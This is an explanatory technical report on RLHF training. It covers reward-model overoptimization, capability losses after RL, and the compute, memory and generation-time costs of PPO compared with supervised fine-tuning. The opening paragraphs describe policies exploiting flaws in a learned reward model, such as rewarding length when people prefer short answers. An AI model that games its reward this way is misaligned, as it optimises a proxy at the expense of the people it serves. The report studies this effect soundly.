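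Gao and colleagues describe two ways in which the learned score can diverge from the true score. If the learned score equals the true score plus random error, choosing answers with high learned scores also favors answers whose errors raised their scores. When the true score and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in the learned score is a gain in the true score. This slows the rise in the true score but cannot reverse it. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In other InstructGPT experiments, the team had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

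Their results also cast doubt on how much the KL penalty helps. At a given distance from its starting point, a policy trained with the penalty reached a higher learned score but no higher gold score. The penalty worked much like stopping the run early. This may be consistent with the poor ratings people gave InstructGPT without the penalty (β = 0), because an unpenalized policy moves further from its starting point in the same number of updates. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may depend on their training settings.

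*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train no separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers, and the curve from Gao and colleagues fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

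In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only about 40% over that 500-fold range. Their theory implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow no faster than log M.

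The slow growth is better established than the exact formula. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), while a straight line in M fitted badly. Aouad and colleagues chose or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they have not shown that the rule holds for PPO.

Gao and colleagues also estimate how much it would help to collect new comparisons partway through training. They calculate that splitting a total distance d into k rounds, each with a retrained reward model, would raise the final gold score by b · d · log k. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round.

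Both gold-model experiments treat the labels as correct by definition, so they leave out labellers' mistakes, which are a further source of error.

### Losses on other tasks

Training on customers' prompts can also damage abilities that those prompts rarely use. Ouyang and colleagues compared versions of the 175-billion-parameter model on standard tests, with worked examples in each prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
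|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and reasoning with numbers) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in to limit these losses adds a third term to the objective:

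E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(z)]

where z is a passage of GPT-3's pretraining text. The new term rewards the policy for predicting such text well. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and used eight passages for every rollout, which doubled the training time. Labellers liked the resulting answers about as much as before.

A stronger KL penalty did not achieve the same result. In experiments on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, OpenAI raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on the SQuADv2 and DROP benchmarks still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty covers only the policy's answers to customers' prompts, few of which resemble the questions in these benchmarks.

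Mixing in pretraining text had limits too. The mixed model scored 15.2 on DROP without worked examples in the prompt, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. The supervised model scored only 15.8, so the RL stage was probably not the main cause of the lower score. When OpenAI trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell slightly below GPT-3's again.

The added text also made the model less truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 19% of the time. PPO raised this to 52%, but adding pretraining text lowered it to 29%. The largest model kept most of its gain, rising from 25% to 75% with PPO alone and to 69% with the added text.

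### Why every iteration needs new answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses text that exists before training begins, so developers can train on it repeatedly. OpenAI trained its supervised models on the same demonstrations 16 times. In the RL stage, the policy trains on its own answers. After a few updates, those answers no longer represent what the policy would generate, and clipping blocks further gains from tokens whose probabilities have already moved far in the intended direction. InstructGPT's policy therefore had to generate about 20 new answers for every demonstration in the supervised set, and it trained on each one only once.

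Supervised fine-tuning amounts to using the policy gradient with an advantage of 1 for every token of a demonstration, so it directly reinforces only text that someone else has written. The RL stage trains the model on its own answers, so it can also make bad answers less probable, including mistakes that no contractor would think to write down. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLHF generalises far better across different kinds of task than supervised fine-tuning. However, each round of RL updates has to wait while the policy writes a new batch of answers, one token at a time.

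## The computation and memory in one training step

A PPO step runs four models (the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model), while supervised fine-tuning runs one. *REAL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2024) breaks the step into six operations. The policy generates an answer, the other three models each process it once, and the program then trains the policy and the critic. Counting these operations gives an estimate of how much more arithmetic and memory PPO needs than supervised fine-tuning, and how much each model contributes.

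### Counting the arithmetic

Most of a language model's parameters are entries in large matrices. To process a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running sum. With two operations per parameter, a forward pass through a network with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token. These are floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are arithmetic on decimal numbers.

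Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed. At every layer, it calculates the gradient for that layer's parameters and the error to pass back to the previous layer. Across all layers, each of these two calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so a full training pass takes about 6N operations per token.

If all four models have N parameters, the costs are:

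| Operation | Model | Cost per answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the answer | Policy | 2N |
| Score the answer | Reward model | 2N |
| Compute each token's original probability | Reference model | 2N |
| Predict the reward still to come | Critic | 2N |
| Train on the answer | Policy | 6N |
| Train on the answer | Critic | 6N |
| Total | | 20N |

Supervised fine-tuning takes 6N operations per token, so PPO needs about 3.3 times as much arithmetic for text of the same length. Developers discard the critic after training, but it accounts for 8N operations per token, as many as the policy.

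PPO can also train on the same answers several times. With four training passes, generation and scoring still require 8N of computation, but training requires 4 × 12N = 48N, for a total of 56N. That is 9.3 times the computation of one pass of supervised fine-tuning, or 2.3 times that of four passes (24N).

InstructGPT's policy trained on each answer once, so the 20N figure applies to it. In *HybridFlow*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) also used one pass in their tests of RLHF software. Both teams updated the policy eight times per batch, but this does not multiply the computation by eight, because each update uses a different eighth of the answers.

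For four models with 70 billion parameters and an answer of 1,000 tokens, the total is

20 × (70 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations

Supervised fine-tuning on an answer of this length would take 4.2 × 10¹⁴.

The count leaves out the prompt, which every model must also process. If the prompt is as long as the answer, the computation for both methods doubles and the ratio between them stays the same. The count also leaves out the part of attention that compares each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Mei and colleagues used, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, this part adds only about 2% for a text of 2,048 tokens. It would equal the 2N term for a text of about 107,000 tokens, so the simple count is too low for very long answers.

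### Counting the memory

A frozen model needs memory only for its weights, which usually take 2 bytes per parameter. A model in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight used in calculations | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 |
| More precise master copy of the weight | 4 |
| Running average of recent gradients | 4 |
| Running average of their squares | 4 |

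Adam, the optimiser that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, uses the two averages to set the size of each parameter's update. The master copy is necessary because many updates are too small to change a parameter stored as a 2-byte number.

A model with 70 billion parameters takes 1,120 GB of memory in training and 140 GB when frozen. The policy and critic are both trained, so they need 2,240 GB together, and the frozen reward and reference models need another 280 GB. The total is about 2.5 TB, which would require 32 chips with 80 GB of memory each. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model would need 14 chips.

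The 16-byte figure varies with the software. Ouyang and colleagues describe 2-byte weights with 4-byte master copies, as in the table. Sheng and colleagues stored gradients in 4 bytes instead of 2. This raises the figure to 18 bytes and the total to 2.8 TB, or the memory of 35 chips.

Some of this memory is needed only part of the time. Mei and colleagues distinguish static memory, which stays occupied throughout training, from active memory, which the program can free between operations. Gradients and optimiser state, which are static in their system, take up 1.96 TB of the 2.5 TB, counting the master copies as optimiser state. The weights of all four models take only 0.56 TB, so moving idle models off the chips saves relatively little. Some software can also move the optimiser state to the computer's ordinary memory. Other software, such as OpenRLHF, uses more memory than the calculation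 suggests because it keeps a second copy of the policy for generating answers, which would add 140 GB.

### Memory beyond the models

Even with efficient software, 32 chips is a minimum, because the chips must also hold intermediate results. During training, these include activations, the outputs of each layer that the backward pass needs. During generation, they include a cache of two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, which the policy would otherwise have to recompute for each new token.

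The size of the cache follows from the model's design. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model stores keys and values in 80 layers, with 8 heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

A prompt and answer totalling 2,048 tokens therefore need about 0.67 GB. Generating 512 such answers at once would take 344 GB, more than twice the memory of the policy's weights. The smaller 13-billion-parameter model in the same experiments needs 2.5 times as much cache per token because, although it has only 40 layers, each layer has 40 key-value heads.

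The policy's output can take up as much memory as its cache. At every position, the policy produces a number for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. Mei and colleagues calculate that these numbers take up 250 GB for 512 texts of 2,048 tokens. They had 128 H100 chips, four times the minimum calculated above, but the largest critic they could train alongside a 70-billion-parameter policy had 13 billion parameters. Sheng and colleagues, however, ran four 70-billion-parameter models on clusters of up to 128 chips with 80 GB each, so the limit depends on the software, the vocabulary and the batch size as well as the number of parameters.

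### Models of different sizes

Developers do not have to make all four models the same size. Suppose the policy and reference model have P parameters each, and the critic and reward model have C each. With one training pass, the costs are

arithmetic per answer token = 10P + 10C

memory in bytes = 18P + 18C

Supervised fine-tuning of the policy costs 6P and 16P. The table applies these formulas to model sizes from real systems and experiments:

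| Policy and reference model | Critic and reward model | Operations per answer token | Relative to supervised fine-tuning | Memory | Relative to supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.40 trillion | 3.3 times | 2.5 TB | 2.3 times |
| 175 billion (InstructGPT) | 6 billion | 1.81 trillion | 1.7 times | 3.3 TB | 1.2 times |
| 70 billion (Mei and colleagues) | 13 billion | 0.83 trillion | 2.0 times | 1.5 TB | 1.3 times |
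| 13 billion (Sheng and colleagues) | 70 billion | 0.83 trillion | 10.6 times | 1.5 TB | 7.2 times |

Using small critics and reward models almost halved the arithmetic and memory for the largest InstructGPT model. With four models of 175 billion parameters, each token would have taken 3.5 trillion operations, and the models would have needed 6.3 TB of memory. Using smaller models seems to have sacrificed little quality, since Ouyang and colleagues report that 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies in preliminary experiments. Even if the critic and reward model required no computation, PPO would take 1.7 times the arithmetic of supervised fine-tuning, because the policy still has to generate answers and the reference model still has to process them.

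Sheng and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, a 13-billion-parameter policy with a critic and a reward model of 70 billion parameters each, because they expected larger models in these roles to give better results. By the formula, 84% of the arithmetic then goes to the critic and reward model, which users never interact with. Gao and colleagues found that a policy can move further against a larger reward model before its answers get worse. This gives some support for a larger reward model, but not for a larger critic, which accounts for most of the extra arithmetic. Sheng and colleagues measured speed, so their test does not show whether the larger models improved the answers.

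The formula also omits the eight passages of pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in for every InstructGPT answer. If each passage was as long as the answer, they would add 8 × 6P = 48P operations per answer token, compared with about 10P for everything else. Yet adding them only doubled the training time, so the number of operations doesn't reliably predict how long training takes.

### Adapters and shared weights

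Most of the memory goes to gradients and optimiser state, so training fewer parameters saves a great deal. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the model uses

W + B · A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 128, B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows, so together they contain about 1 million. Only these numbers need gradients and optimiser state.

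LoRA saves less arithmetic than memory. The forward pass still uses every original weight, and the backward pass still carries the error through every layer. But the backward pass can skip calculating gradients for the frozen weights, which reduces a training pass from about 6N to about 4N and the PPO step from 20N to 16N.

*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used adapters to reduce the number of models stored in memory as well. With LoRA, the policy differs from the reference model only in its adapter, so switching the adapter off recovers the reference model without storing a separate copy. Switching off the critic's adapter recovers the reward model in the same way.

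Their Hydra-PPO uses one underlying network for all four roles. The network has one output layer for predicting tokens, another for scoring answers, and separate adapters for the policy and critic. With both adapters off, a single pass can produce the reference model's probabilities and the reward model's score, which saves another 2N.

For 70-billion-parameter Llama models, adapters of rank 128 on every weight matrix would contain about 1.7 billion parameters each. The calculated costs are:

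| Arrangement | Full networks stored | Arithmetic per answer token | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train all of the policy and critic | 4 | 20N | 2,520 GB |
| Train adapters only | 4 | 16N | about 610 GB |
| Also recover the frozen models by switching adapters off | 2 | 16N | about 330 GB |
| Share one network across all four roles | 1 | 14N | about 190 GB |

All three arrangements with adapters need less memory than the 1,120 GB for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

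Santacroce and colleagues measured the memory use of Llama models with 7 billion parameters on eight chips of 80 GB. The figures below are for each chip:

| Method | Answers processed at once | Models | Activations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all parameters (estimate) | 1 | 111.8 GB | 101.3 GB | 220 GB |
| PPO with LoRA | 1 | 53.2 GB | 12.5 GB | 68.0 GB |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 15.9 GB | 52.8 GB | 71.1 GB |

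The memory measurements from the LoRA and Hydra-PPO runs fit the rule of 2 bytes per frozen parameter. Under that rule, four networks with 7 billion parameters each should take 56 GB, and one should take 14 GB. Santacroce and colleagues report that switching adapters off saved about 20% of memory. Removing one 14 GB network from a total of 68 GB would save roughly the same share, so removing two should save about 40%.

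The 220 GB figure for full PPO is less reliable. Full PPO did not fit on their chips, so they measured a 1.3-billion-parameter model and scaled up the result. The estimate gives full PPO eight times as much activation memory as LoRA for the same number of answers. The use of adapters does not obviously explain such a large difference.

They claim that PPO needs over three times the memory of supervised fine-tuning, whereas the calculation for four equal models gives 2.3 times. Part of the difference arises because their software split the optimiser state across the eight chips but stored the weights and gradients in full on each one. With this setup, the same byte counts give 105 GB per chip for PPO and 38.5 GB for supervised fine-tuning, a ratio of 2.7. Activations could account for the rest.

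Hydra-PPO used the memory it saved to process four answers at once instead of one, which cut the time per answer by 65%. The activations for the larger batch filled the saved memory, so total memory use did not fall.

The effect on quality is less clear. Santacroce and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers of five methods on four datasets. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Hydra-PPO won an average of 55.5% of comparisons against the other methods, PPO with LoRA won 50.7%, and supervised fine-tuning won 48.6%. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model and two of the datasets, PPO with LoRA did better than Hydra-PPO, with average win rates of 56.6% and 52.3%. The researchers suspect that the smaller network had too little capacity to serve both purposes. A version in which the policy and critic also shared an adapter did worse than supervised fine-tuning at both sizes.

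These tests don't measure how much adapters reduce quality in the RL stage, because the team never trained all the parameters with PPO for comparison. They did compare the two methods in supervised fine-tuning, and adapters gave worse results. Sharing a network also restricts the training data, since Hydra-PPO needs pairs of answers even for its supervised stage. Developers who share a network can't use a much smaller reward model, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, so sharing saves less when compared with a system that has one.

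### Removing a model

Some methods do without one of the models entirely. If all four have 70 billion parameters and developers train all of the policy and critic, removing each model saves:

| Model removed | Arithmetic saved per answer token | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | 8N | 1,120 GB |
| Reward model | 2N | 140 GB |
| Reference model | 2N | 140 GB |

Removing a model can save less in practice, because something else has to replace it. ReMax, a method that removes the critic, generates a second answer for comparison. A program that checks mathematics or code can replace the reward model, but running the tests also takes some computation. Developers can also add models. Safe-RLHF uses a fifth network to score the safety of each answer, which adds another 2N of computation and 140 GB of memory.

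Without the critic, reward model and reference model, the step would take 8N operations per token and need 1,120 GB, the same memory as supervised fine-tuning. Generating the answer accounts for the 2N operations per token beyond those of supervised fine-tuning, but it takes longer than that count suggests. In one of Mei and colleagues' runs with four 7-billion-parameter models, scoring passes took about 7 seconds each and training passes about 24 seconds, close to the ratio of three expected from the operation counts. Generation took 44 seconds, about six times as long as a scoring pass, which uses roughly the same number of operations.

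## Why generating answers takes most of the time

A language model runs once for every token it generates, because each token depends on the ones before it. Scoring a finished answer takes a single run, since all its tokens are already known and the chips can process them in parallel. The two jobs take about the same number of operations, but generating a 1,000-token answer takes longer because the chips must read the model's weights from memory 1,000 times instead of once.

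### The memory-bandwidth limit

A chip stores the model's weights in its main memory and must copy them to its arithmetic units to use them. The storage next to those units is far too small to hold a large model, so the chip fetches every weight again for each new token.

If eight Nvidia H100 chips share the 140 GB of weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, each chip holds 17.5 GB and can read up to 3.35 TB per second. One token therefore takes at least

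17.5 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.0052 seconds

or 5.2 milliseconds (ms), and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes at least 5.2 seconds. The arithmetic is much quicker. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 2-byte numbers, so its share of the work for one token takes about 0.018 ms. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would leave the answer taking 5.2 seconds. A reward model of the same size could score the finished answer in about 0.02 seconds.

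Real steps are slower, because the chips also have to exchange partial results at every layer. In *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as it wrote a single answer. Each token took 15.37 ms with the weights divided between two chips and 9.64 ms with eight. Using four times as many chips cut the time per token by 37%, although the time spent reading the weights should have fallen by 75%.

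Generating many answers at once is more efficient because the chip can read each weight from memory once and apply it to every answer in the batch. Each 2-byte weight is used in two operations per answer, or one operation per byte. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (989 ÷ 3.35), so arithmetic replaces memory reading as the limit on speed only at roughly 300 answers. In Zhao and colleagues' test with eight chips, a step for 128 answers took 30.87 ms, about 3.2 times as long as a step for one, so the chips produced about 40 times as many tokens per second.

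The figure of 300 leaves out the cache of keys and values, which the chips also have to read at every step. Unlike the weights, the cache is different for each answer, so a larger batch does not spread its cost. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the cache takes up about 0.49 GB per answer when the prompt and the text written so far come to 1,500 tokens. The table gives the shortest possible times for one step on eight H100s, assuming that reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly:

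| Answers at once | Reading the weights | Reading the cache | Arithmetic | Tokens per second | Share of arithmetic capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 ms | 0.02 ms | 0.02 ms | 190 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 5.2 ms | 0.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 5,500 | 10% |
| 300 | 5.2 ms | 5.5 ms | 5.3 ms | 28,000 | 49% |
| 700 | 5.2 ms | 12.8 ms | 12.4 ms | 39,000 | 69% |

At this length, reading an answer's cache takes slightly longer than the arithmetic for its next token. The two take the same time at about 1,450 tokens. For longer texts, reading from memory still limits the speed, however many answers the chips process together.

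The cache also has to fit in memory. Eight chips with 80 GB each have 500 GB left after storing the weights, enough for about 1,000 answers of 1,500 tokens each or about 95 answers of 16,000 tokens each. Chips that also hold the critic, the reward model or the optimiser state have less room for the cache.

Adding chips increases speed, but less than proportionally. Sheng and colleagues used batches of 1,024 prompts on clusters of up to 128 chips. If 128 chips held 16 copies of a policy, each copy would generate only 64 answers, too few to keep its arithmetic units busy. From their smallest clusters to their largest, speed grew on average only 67% as much as the number of chips.

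### Long answers and idle chips

Answers in a batch finish at different times, so the batch shrinks while the program waits for the longest one. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. The median answer had 378 tokens, and 5% had more than 1,373. In a batch of 512 answers with these lengths, half would be finished after 378 steps of one token each, but about 26 would still be running after 1,373.

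Answers to reasoning problems vary even more in length. Zhao and colleagues found that 10.9% of their Llama model's answers exceeded 8,000 tokens and 2.2% exceeded 16,000. At that rate, a batch of 128 answers would contain, on average, nearly three longer than 16,000 tokens. Depending on the length limit, the model spent 46% to 82% of generation time finishing the last remaining answer.

The imbalance also occurs between copies of the policy. At one point in a test by Wang and colleagues, one copy was generating 24 answers at 1,453 tokens per second while another was generating one answer at 103 tokens per second. When the researchers moved five answers from the first copy to the second, the first barely slowed down and the combined speed rose by 40%.

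The training step also takes longer because each stage depends on the results of the one before. If each model has its own chips, some chips are idle at every stage.

The updated weights also have to reach the chips that generate answers. A 70-billion-parameter policy requires moving 140 GB in every iteration. Sheng and colleagues cite a system in which this transfer took up to 36.4% of the iteration time when training and generation used different chips. Even when they share chips, software usually has to divide the weights differently for each task, because training benefits from splitting the model into more pieces than generation does.

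### How much of the time generation takes

The share of time that goes to generation varies with the length of the answers, the hardware and the software. These figures come from several systems:

| Source | Models and hardware | Answers | Generation's share of run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | not specified | not specified | more than 68.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, eight A40s | reasoning problems, various length limits | 64–82% |
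| Zhao and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, eight H100s | reasoning problems, up to 24,000 tokens | 78% |
| Sheng and colleagues, testing NeMo-Aligner | 7 to 70 billion parameters, up to 128 A100s | 1,024 tokens each | up to 81% |
| Mei and colleagues | four models of 7 billion parameters, H100s | chat-style RLHF run | about 39% |

The last figure is calculated from the timings of the run described earlier, in which generation was the longest operation but took less than half the total time. NeMo-Aligner's share is high because it generated text without a cache and had to reprocess the earlier tokens at every step. Zhao and colleagues used an algorithm without a critic, which reduces the other work and so raises generation's share.

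There is good evidence that generation takes most of the time in RLHF when answers are long, but it may not be the bottleneck when answers are short and the software is good. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. Generating the summaries on one A100 GPU took half as long as training on three.

Chip utilisation is harder to compare. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports utilisation below 40% during generation on A40, A100 and H200 chips, for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but does not define the measure. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is running any program, which can be high even when most of the chip's arithmetic units are idle.

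Zhao and colleagues instead counted arithmetic operations. With a full batch of 128 answers, each A40 performed 13.71 trillion operations per second, about 9% of its peak of roughly 150 trillion. Near the end of generation, when few answers were unfinished, the rate was 0.11 trillion, less than 0.1% of the peak. The 40% figure therefore probably overstates how much of the arithmetic capacity that developers pay for is in use.

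### Placing the models on the chips

Mei and colleagues compare three ways to divide the work. The first spreads every model over the whole cluster, which keeps every chip busy but makes the chips spend much of their time communicating. The second gives each model its own chips, which reduces communication but leaves chips idle when their model isn't running. The third is their own system, which moves weights between chips during the step so that each of the six operations gets an arrangement that suits it. For example, the policy can generate on all the chips, then train on half of them while the critic trains on the other half.

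On 64 chips, each operation can be arranged in more than 500 ways, which gives over 10¹⁶ combined plans. The software times individual layers of each model, uses those timings to estimate how long a plan would take, and searches for a fast one. On Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and 8 to 128 H100s, its plans gave up to 3.58 times the throughput of earlier systems. Compared with hand-designed plans based on Megatron-LM, a widely used training library, the average gain was 54%, rising to 81% with longer texts.

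Sheng and colleagues' system, verl, also lets developers choose which chips each model runs on. The fastest arrangement depended on the size of the cluster. With 16 to 64 A100s, training was fastest when all the models shared the same chips. With 128 chips and 13-billion-parameter models, the fastest arrangement gave 64 chips to the policy, 32 to the critic, and 16 each to the reference and reward models.

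The system also divides the policy into fewer pieces for generation than for training. With a 7-billion-parameter policy on 16 chips, using two pieces instead of eight cut generation time by 60%. For 70-billion-parameter models, regrouping the weights more efficiently cut transfer time by up to 78 seconds (89%) per iteration.

Sheng and colleagues report throughput gains of 1.53 to 20.57 times. The highest figure comes from a comparison with NeMo-Aligner, which had no cache. For PPO, the average gains over DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF were 3.67 and 3.25 times. Sheng and colleagues made every answer the same length, to be fair to systems that cannot handle varied lengths well, so their results do not measure delays from long answers. Later work built on verl tries to reduce these delays.

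### Faster generation

Wang and colleagues use speculative decoding, which uses idle arithmetic capacity to generate several tokens per reading of the policy's weights. A much smaller model drafts the next few tokens, and the policy checks them all in one run. If the policy accepts three drafted tokens, it has generated three tokens with one reading of its weights. Earlier work proved that the method leaves the probabilities of the answers unchanged, so it does not affect what the policy learns from.

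Checking drafted tokens adds almost no time when few answers are being generated, but when there are many, it takes computing capacity that the answers need. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust the number of drafted tokens as the batch shrinks, and move answers from busy copies of the policy to idle ones. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight L40S chips, drafting with a fixed setting made generation 1.18 times as fast. Adjusting the number of drafted tokens raised this to 1.95 times, and also moving answers raised it to 2.32 times.

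The whole training step sped up less than generation did, because scoring and training took as long as before. On chat prompts, generation was on average 2.10 times as fast as in verl, and the complete step was 1.47 times as fast. These speedups imply that generation took about 61% of the step time in verl, and the corresponding results for school mathematics problems imply about 55%. Both shares are below the 68.4% that Wang and colleagues give as the usual minimum.

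Zhao and colleagues change how the chips share the policy during generation. Dividing each copy of the model over eight chips instead of two made a step 26% slower with 128 answers running, because of the extra communication, but 37% faster with only one. Their program therefore starts with several copies of the policy on a few chips each and merges them into one when few answers remain. It switches when the predicted time saved exceeds the time needed to reorganise the weights and caches. Reorganising took 5.5 seconds in one test on A40s, where restarting the generation software would have taken 59 seconds.

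On eight H100s with answers of up to 24,000 tokens, this cut generation from 134.3 to 87.9 seconds and the whole iteration from 172.5 to 125.6 seconds. Gains on A40s, which communicate more slowly, ranged from 5% to 27% and were smallest when the length limit was lowest. Typical chat answers are shorter than any of the limits in these tests, so they would probably benefit less.

Serverless cloud computing is another way to avoid paying for idle chips. A program rents chips for a single task and releases them when the task ends. *RLHFless* (Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) groups prompts whose answers should have similar lengths, so that chips with short answers can finish early. It predicts the lengths from earlier passes over the same prompts. About 70% of the lengths changed by no more than 50 tokens from one pass to the next.

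Wei and colleagues also process each prompt once and reuse the result for all its answers. Repeating this work had taken about 22% of the chips' time in a run that generated four answers per prompt. Together, their changes made training up to 1.35 times as fast and reduced its cost by up to 44.8%. They measured this on 16 L40S chips with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and only simulated larger models.

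### Training while the policy generates

Another way to shorten the step is to run its stages at the same time. Yan and colleagues send each answer to the reward model in pieces, so the reward model can process the beginning while the policy writes the rest. They also start a few more answers than the batch needs. The policy trains on the first ones to finish, and the others continue in the next step.

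With a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H200s, this reduced the time to reach a given reward from 4,300 to 2,300 minutes. Most of the saving came from carrying over unfinished answers, which on its own reduced the time to 2,700 minutes. The baseline was TRL, a popular but not especially fast library. In separate tests against verl and AReaL, Yan and colleagues found that the time per step fell by only 9% to 20%.

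Noukhovitch and colleagues go further and separate generation from training completely. In asynchronous training, one group of chips generates answers while another trains the policy on the previous batch, so neither has to wait unless their speeds differ. This was 25% faster for the 2.8-billion-parameter summariser on four A100s, with no loss of quality. For an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on eight H100s, it reduced training time by 38%. The synchronous and asynchronous versions of the chatbot both beat human-written answers in 57.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

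A developer with good software should expect smaller gains than these, because the ordinary runs used for comparison were not well optimised. In the summarisation test, the ordinary run generated text with a library designed for training, while the asynchronous run used one designed for generation, which Noukhovitch and colleagues found was 12 times as fast with a 7-billion-parameter model. In the chatbot test, both runs used the fast library, but seven chips in the ordinary run were idle while the eighth generated answers. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous systems would probably outperform their setup.

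In asynchronous training, the policy also learns from answers written by an older version of itself. This happens to some extent in ordinary PPO, which usually updates the policy several times on each batch. To measure the effect, Noukhovitch and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch from 1 to 64 while training a 410-million-parameter summariser. PPO did about equally well with one and two updates, and steadily worse with more. Online DPO, which trains on pairs of newly generated answers, was much less affected by old answers, and the asynchronous runs used it instead of PPO. Larger policies were also less affected, but larger reward models made no difference.

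Yan and colleagues found that training on answers five steps old slowed learning and lowered the model's final quality. Their evidence is a single comparison, which they use to motivate their own method. Noukhovitch and colleagues also found that old answers slowed progress with PPO. But the policy there still followed the same trade-off between quality and distance from its starting point, so longer training might have made up the difference.

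A delay of one batch therefore seems much safer than a delay of five, at least with online DPO. In Yan and colleagues' system the delay is usually short, with 78% of answers finishing in the step where they began and another 20% in the next. Larger projects, including Tülu 3, have also used asynchronous training with a one-batch delay.

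## The cost of the whole stage compared with pretraining

The RL stage uses chips inefficiently, but it processes far less text than pretraining. It can therefore take many times as much chip time as supervised fine-tuning and still be a small part of the total for training the model.

### What InstructGPT cost

Ouyang and colleagues report the compute used to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

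| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RL stage, with pretraining text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

The RL stage took 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning but less than 2% as much as pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues call the cost "modest relative to pretraining". They include data collection and experimental runs in that claim, but their figures cover only the final runs.

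Most of the twelvefold difference seems to come from the pretraining text, not from reinforcement learning. Suppose every text in both stages took up the full 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 can process at once. The operation counts from the earlier sections then give:

| Part of the training | Texts processed | Operations per token | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 demonstrations, 16 times each | 1.05 trillion | 5.1 |
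| RL stage: the policy's answers | 256,000 | 1.81 trillion | 11 |
| RL stage: pretraining passages | 8 × 256,000 | 1.05 trillion | 51 |

These estimates come to 5.1 and 62 petaflop/s-days, each within 4% of the published figure. If they are right, reinforcement learning itself used about twice as much compute as supervised fine-tuning and 0.3% as much as pretraining. The other five-sixths of the RL stage's compute went to ordinary next-token prediction. Most prompts and answers were much shorter than 2,048 tokens, so the amount of useful computation was probably smaller still.

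Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was more cost-effective than building a larger model. They based this on labellers preferring the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, but that preference also reflects the supervised stage, which takes much less compute.

### How the share has grown

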